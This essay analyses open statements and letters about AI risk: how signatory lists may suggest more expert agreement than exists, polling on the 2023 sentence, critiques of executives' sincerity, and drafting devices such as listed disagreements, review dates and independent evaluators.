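Nobody seems to have directly tested what readers infer from a list of names under an open statement about AI. In a simple experiment, half the participants would see the 2023 sentence with its best-known signatories, and the other half would also learn that these people disagree about policy. Everyone would then estimate how many signatories supported, say, government licences.

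Polls have instead asked whether people agree with the sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports another poll, in which 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other priorities were more important, often climate change. This group seems to have understood "global priority" as a place in a ranking, although the sentence only puts AI "alongside" other risks. The polls don't show how those who agreed understood the sentence.

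There is better evidence that beliefs about expert agreement affect opinion. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus made people think scientists agreed more. That belief made them more hopeful about AI and more willing to support research on it. A list of signatories that made experts look more united than they are might therefore change people's opinions too. But the messages in the experiments were about the benefits of AI, and they stated the consensus outright instead of leaving people to infer it.

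The evidence on politicians is limited to individual cases. Senator Sanders quoted the 2025 statement in support of a moratorium on data centres, though its signatories had not requested one. Vice President JD Vance became more suspicious when AI companies asked for regulation. According to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, he thought their requests came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

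### Taking credit for concern

Vance's suspicion resembles Karpf's objection to Amodei's September essay. Karpf wrote that Amodei's suggestions "all sound appealing" at a high enough level of abstraction, but that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. An executive can thus earn a reputation for responsibility with a general statement and still resist any particular rule.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered a cruder version of this in October. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that the executives can't have invented the danger to sell their products, because they were warning about it before they had AI companies. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's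 continued existence. Alexander adds that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried.

This is convincing evidence of sincerity, but Karpf already thinks that Amodei is sincere. His complaint is that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and an executive's old warnings can't disprove that. Altman's warnings even support Karpf a little, because in 2015 Altman wanted governments to regulate superhuman AI, and nine years later his company opposed California's bill.

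A better reply is that people can later hold signatories to their words, but this works only when the words are definite enough. Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", so critics could compare OpenAI's November terms with his promise and conclude that they fell short. "Global priority" is too vague for such a comparison. Karpf's objection is therefore hard to answer for the 2023 sentence, though easier for a promise like Altman's.

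### Consensus in place of argument

An open statement might also do harm by replacing a debate that would have led to better policy. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, examined how this happened with a group of American geneticists whom the National Academy of Sciences had asked for the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. In their 1956 report, the geneticists presented a joint position on the main questions but withheld how much they disagreed about how to calculate their results and how uncertain those results were.

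They were worried about their credibility and authority. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post about the article, quotes two reasons such experts might give. One is the paternalistic idea that the public benefits from hearing one voice, as children supposedly do when parents hide their differences. The other is that experts who openly contradict each other may lose their standing as experts. But an official who had known about the different calculations could have asked which assumptions the safe dose depended on.

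Open letters on AI probably hide less, because many signatories argue with each other in public. Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement partly because he preferred to put effort into practical, incremental work. Zvi answered that he supported such work but did not see why it should crowd out statements of shared concern. Ball has since joined OpenAI and signed the July 2026 letter. He wrote that he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing so would be negligent.

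The July letter also gives some support to the idea that a shared statement can start a debate. Within about a day, Tim Fist pointed out that the letter did not specify any intervention, and suggested starting with transparency, more government expertise and better enforcement of chip export controls. Zvi agreed but wanted diplomacy to begin at the same time, since it takes longer. Both made their suggestions without waiting for the signatories to settle their differences.

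Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present problems such as bias. This is reassuring about the public's attention, but the experiments didn't test whether a legislature with time for only one AI bill would choose a worse one because experts had left their disagreements out of a letter.

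### Six ways to say more without losing everyone

Drafters have several ways to keep a coalition broad while giving readers a more accurate idea of it. Nobody has measured how many signatures each one loses, so the last column of the table below is a judgement.

| Device | Real example | Likely cost in signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Publish signatories' comments | The 76 personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier* | Almost none, because commenting is optional |
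| Define the key term | "Superintelligence" in the preamble of the 2025 statement | Small if the definition is far from existing products, larger if it covers them |
| List the points not agreed | The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 | Small, though the text sounds less impressive |
| Grade the demands | Tools now and a decision later, in *Pacing the Frontier* | None at the first step, more at each later one |
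| Set a review date | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Moderate, because signatories must answer again |
| Name an interpreter | METR as an evaluator inside Anthropic | Probably the highest, because signatories lose control of the meaning |

Comments take little effort to write but are easy to miss. Only about one in fifteen signatories of the July letter wrote one, so a reader still can't tell what the rest think.

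A list of disagreements covers all the signatories and can make a text more credible. When Henry Kissinger prepared for President Nixon's visit to China, he brought a draft communiqué full of vague agreement. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, rejected it and proposed that each government state its own views. In the final text, the two governments give their views on Vietnam, Korea and Taiwan in separate passages, followed by the points on which they agreed. This made clear to readers that Washington and Beijing had not become allies. An open letter would need only a sentence or two to state its signatories' disagreements.

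Zvi considers the graded demand one of the July letter's best moves, but people who agree to a first step may never take the second. In September, Altman committed only to the first of Amodei's three steps.

A review date would make that visible. In 1968, several governments did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that a conference would decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The organisers of an AI statement could announce that they will ask every signatory again in a year and publish the answers. Zvi has suggested asking the 2023 signatories to reaffirm the sentence they signed. An executive who expects to change his mind might refuse to sign on those terms, and it would be useful to know that.

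It is hard to keep an interpreter independent. Karpf wonders who will pay evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. He thinks company-approved evaluators will be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

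The best evidence on how definite wording affects who signs comes from two letters of 2023. The pause letter asked companies to stop particular work, and Roose noted that it "did not have many signatures from the leading A.I. labs". Two months later, the chief executives of three of those labs signed a one-sentence statement that made no demands. The comparison is rough, since different organisers wrote the letters and approached people in different ways.

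### One sentence, written two ways

In the July letter, the signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Soares would have written "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi also preferred this wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

A broad statement could read, "Some of us want AI development to slow down now and others doubt that it ever should, but we all want the US government to have, by the end of 2027, working tools for slowing it."

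> *Narrow:* The US government should forbid companies from using AI to design more capable AI until independent testers have shown that people can control the result.

Gao and Ball could probably both sign the broad version, and no careful reporter could describe it as a call for a slowdown. It also includes a date on which anyone can check what the government has done. A few people might not sign because they don't want their names under a text that includes their colleagues' doubts or fears.

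Ball would presumably refuse to sign the narrow version, and so would the OpenAI employee who signed the July letter while saying he was "not in favor of stopping". Amodei might also refuse, since he proposes waiting 60 to 90 days. Gao could well accept it. A legislator could start drafting from the narrow version immediately, though she would still have to define "more capable" and decide who the testers are.
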